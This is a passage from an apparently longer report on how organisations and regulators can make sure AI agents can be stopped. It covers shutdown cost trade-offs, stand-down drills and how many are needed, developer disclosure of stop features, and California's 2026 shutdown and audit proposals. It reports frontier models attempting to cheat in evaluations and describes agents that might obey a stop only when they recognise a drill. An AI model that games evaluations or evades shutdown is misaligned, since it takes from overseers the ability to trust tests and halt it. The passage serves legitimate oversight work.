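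c + (1 − s)(hT + C) < C

Suppose that withdrawing one tool costs €1,000 and works 80% of the time, that staff need 10 minutes to notice when it fails, and that closing the whole payments system for the afternoon costs €50,000. If the fault does €h of harm a minute, withdrawing the tool first and closing the system only if that fails costs €11,000 + 2h on average. This is better than closing the system immediately as long as the harm stays below €19,500 a minute. If staff have little idea what is wrong and withdrawing the tool works only 20% of the time, the limit falls to €1,125 a minute. Uncertainty about the fault is therefore a reason to stop more of the system, although it often makes people hesitate.

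A stop can also affect every agent on a job without destroying anything. One way is to hold all the job's outgoing actions for ten minutes, while staff release the harmless ones as they identify them. This seems the best first move where a short delay is safe, but it isn't an option for a car in traffic or a reactor's cooling system.

### Drills

A deployer can measure how reliable its own chain of interruption points is by running drills. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, in Homeland Security News Wire, recommends stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. It recommends drilling agents as a team, because the July incident showed that agents together can do things that individual tests miss. It also advises giving agents no access until they pass.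 The advice is sound, but the article reports no results from actual drills.

A drill that covers all five links could run like this:

1. Staff set a team of agents to work on copies of the real services, so that nothing they do has outside effects.
2. An organiser introduces a fault without warning the people on duty, and records when they notice it, when they decide and when they give the order.
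3. The organiser checks the logs of the services for any action after the stop. The agents' own statements that they have stopped don't count.
4. Everyone waits long enough for timers, supervisor software and scheduled jobs to restart something.
5. The team repeats the drill with one stop deliberately disabled, to see whether the other works alone.

The unannounced fault matters because a scheduled drill tests only the mechanism. In a checklist for companies facing automated attacks, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, similarly asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday, and when the company last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper".

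Checking the services directly also guards against agents that behave differently under test. According to Perez, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had attempted to cheat in evaluations. An agent that recognises a drill may obey a stop message it would otherwise ignore. Revoking a credential works the same way in a drill as in an emergency, so drills give better evidence about stops that don't need the agent's cooperation.

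Even so, a few successful drills prove little. A stop that fails 1 time in 100 will pass 50 drills in a row about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, a company needs 299 drills without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At one drill a week, that takes almost six years. Software can run the technical part every night and finish in ten months, but the company can't run surprise drills for its staff that often.

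Showing that two stops rarely fail together takes even longer. A company would need about 2,770 faultless joint drills to show that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 925, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Claims that a combination of stops is very reliable will therefore nearly always rest on an assumption about how independently the stops fail. Looking for accounts, networks and people that the stops share is a better use of time than running thousands of extra drills.

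### What developers disclose and what outsiders can verify

Customers can't run most of these tests on a provider's systems, so they depend on what the provider publishes. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, reviewed 30 deployed agents. As Perez summarises it, developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in the index had no public information. Some developers may have good stops they don't describe, but customers can't tell.

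Perez also examined four companies' policies. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI apply to their most capable models provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 goes somewhat further, requiring developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every place where the system runs. A customer needs that last figure to work out how many actions an agent could still complete. But the standard doesn't require anyone to build these capabilities.

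California has tried to replace such self-description with outside checks. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most capable models. According to Financial Express, the order called for ongoing independent verification that the shutoffs work. A single inspection would soon be out of date, since every new model, tool or account can open another route. Five days later, Newsom named four expert advisers. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) listed independent verifiers working inside AI companies among the proposals under consideration.

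Under recommendations released in California on 18 November, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). CalMatters, in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes still need legislation, which California's lawmakers could propose from 7 December.

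A demonstration is better evidence than a written plan, but its strength depends on what the developer has to demonstrate. Switching off a model in a quiet test shows that the shutdown order arrives and takes effect. It doesn't show that anyone would notice the danger, or that customers' programs would stop instead of switching to another provider. A verifier should choose when the test happens and measure the time from the first sign of a fault to the last action at any outside service.

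The verifier also needs to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent enough. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company could no longer choose who tests its off switch.
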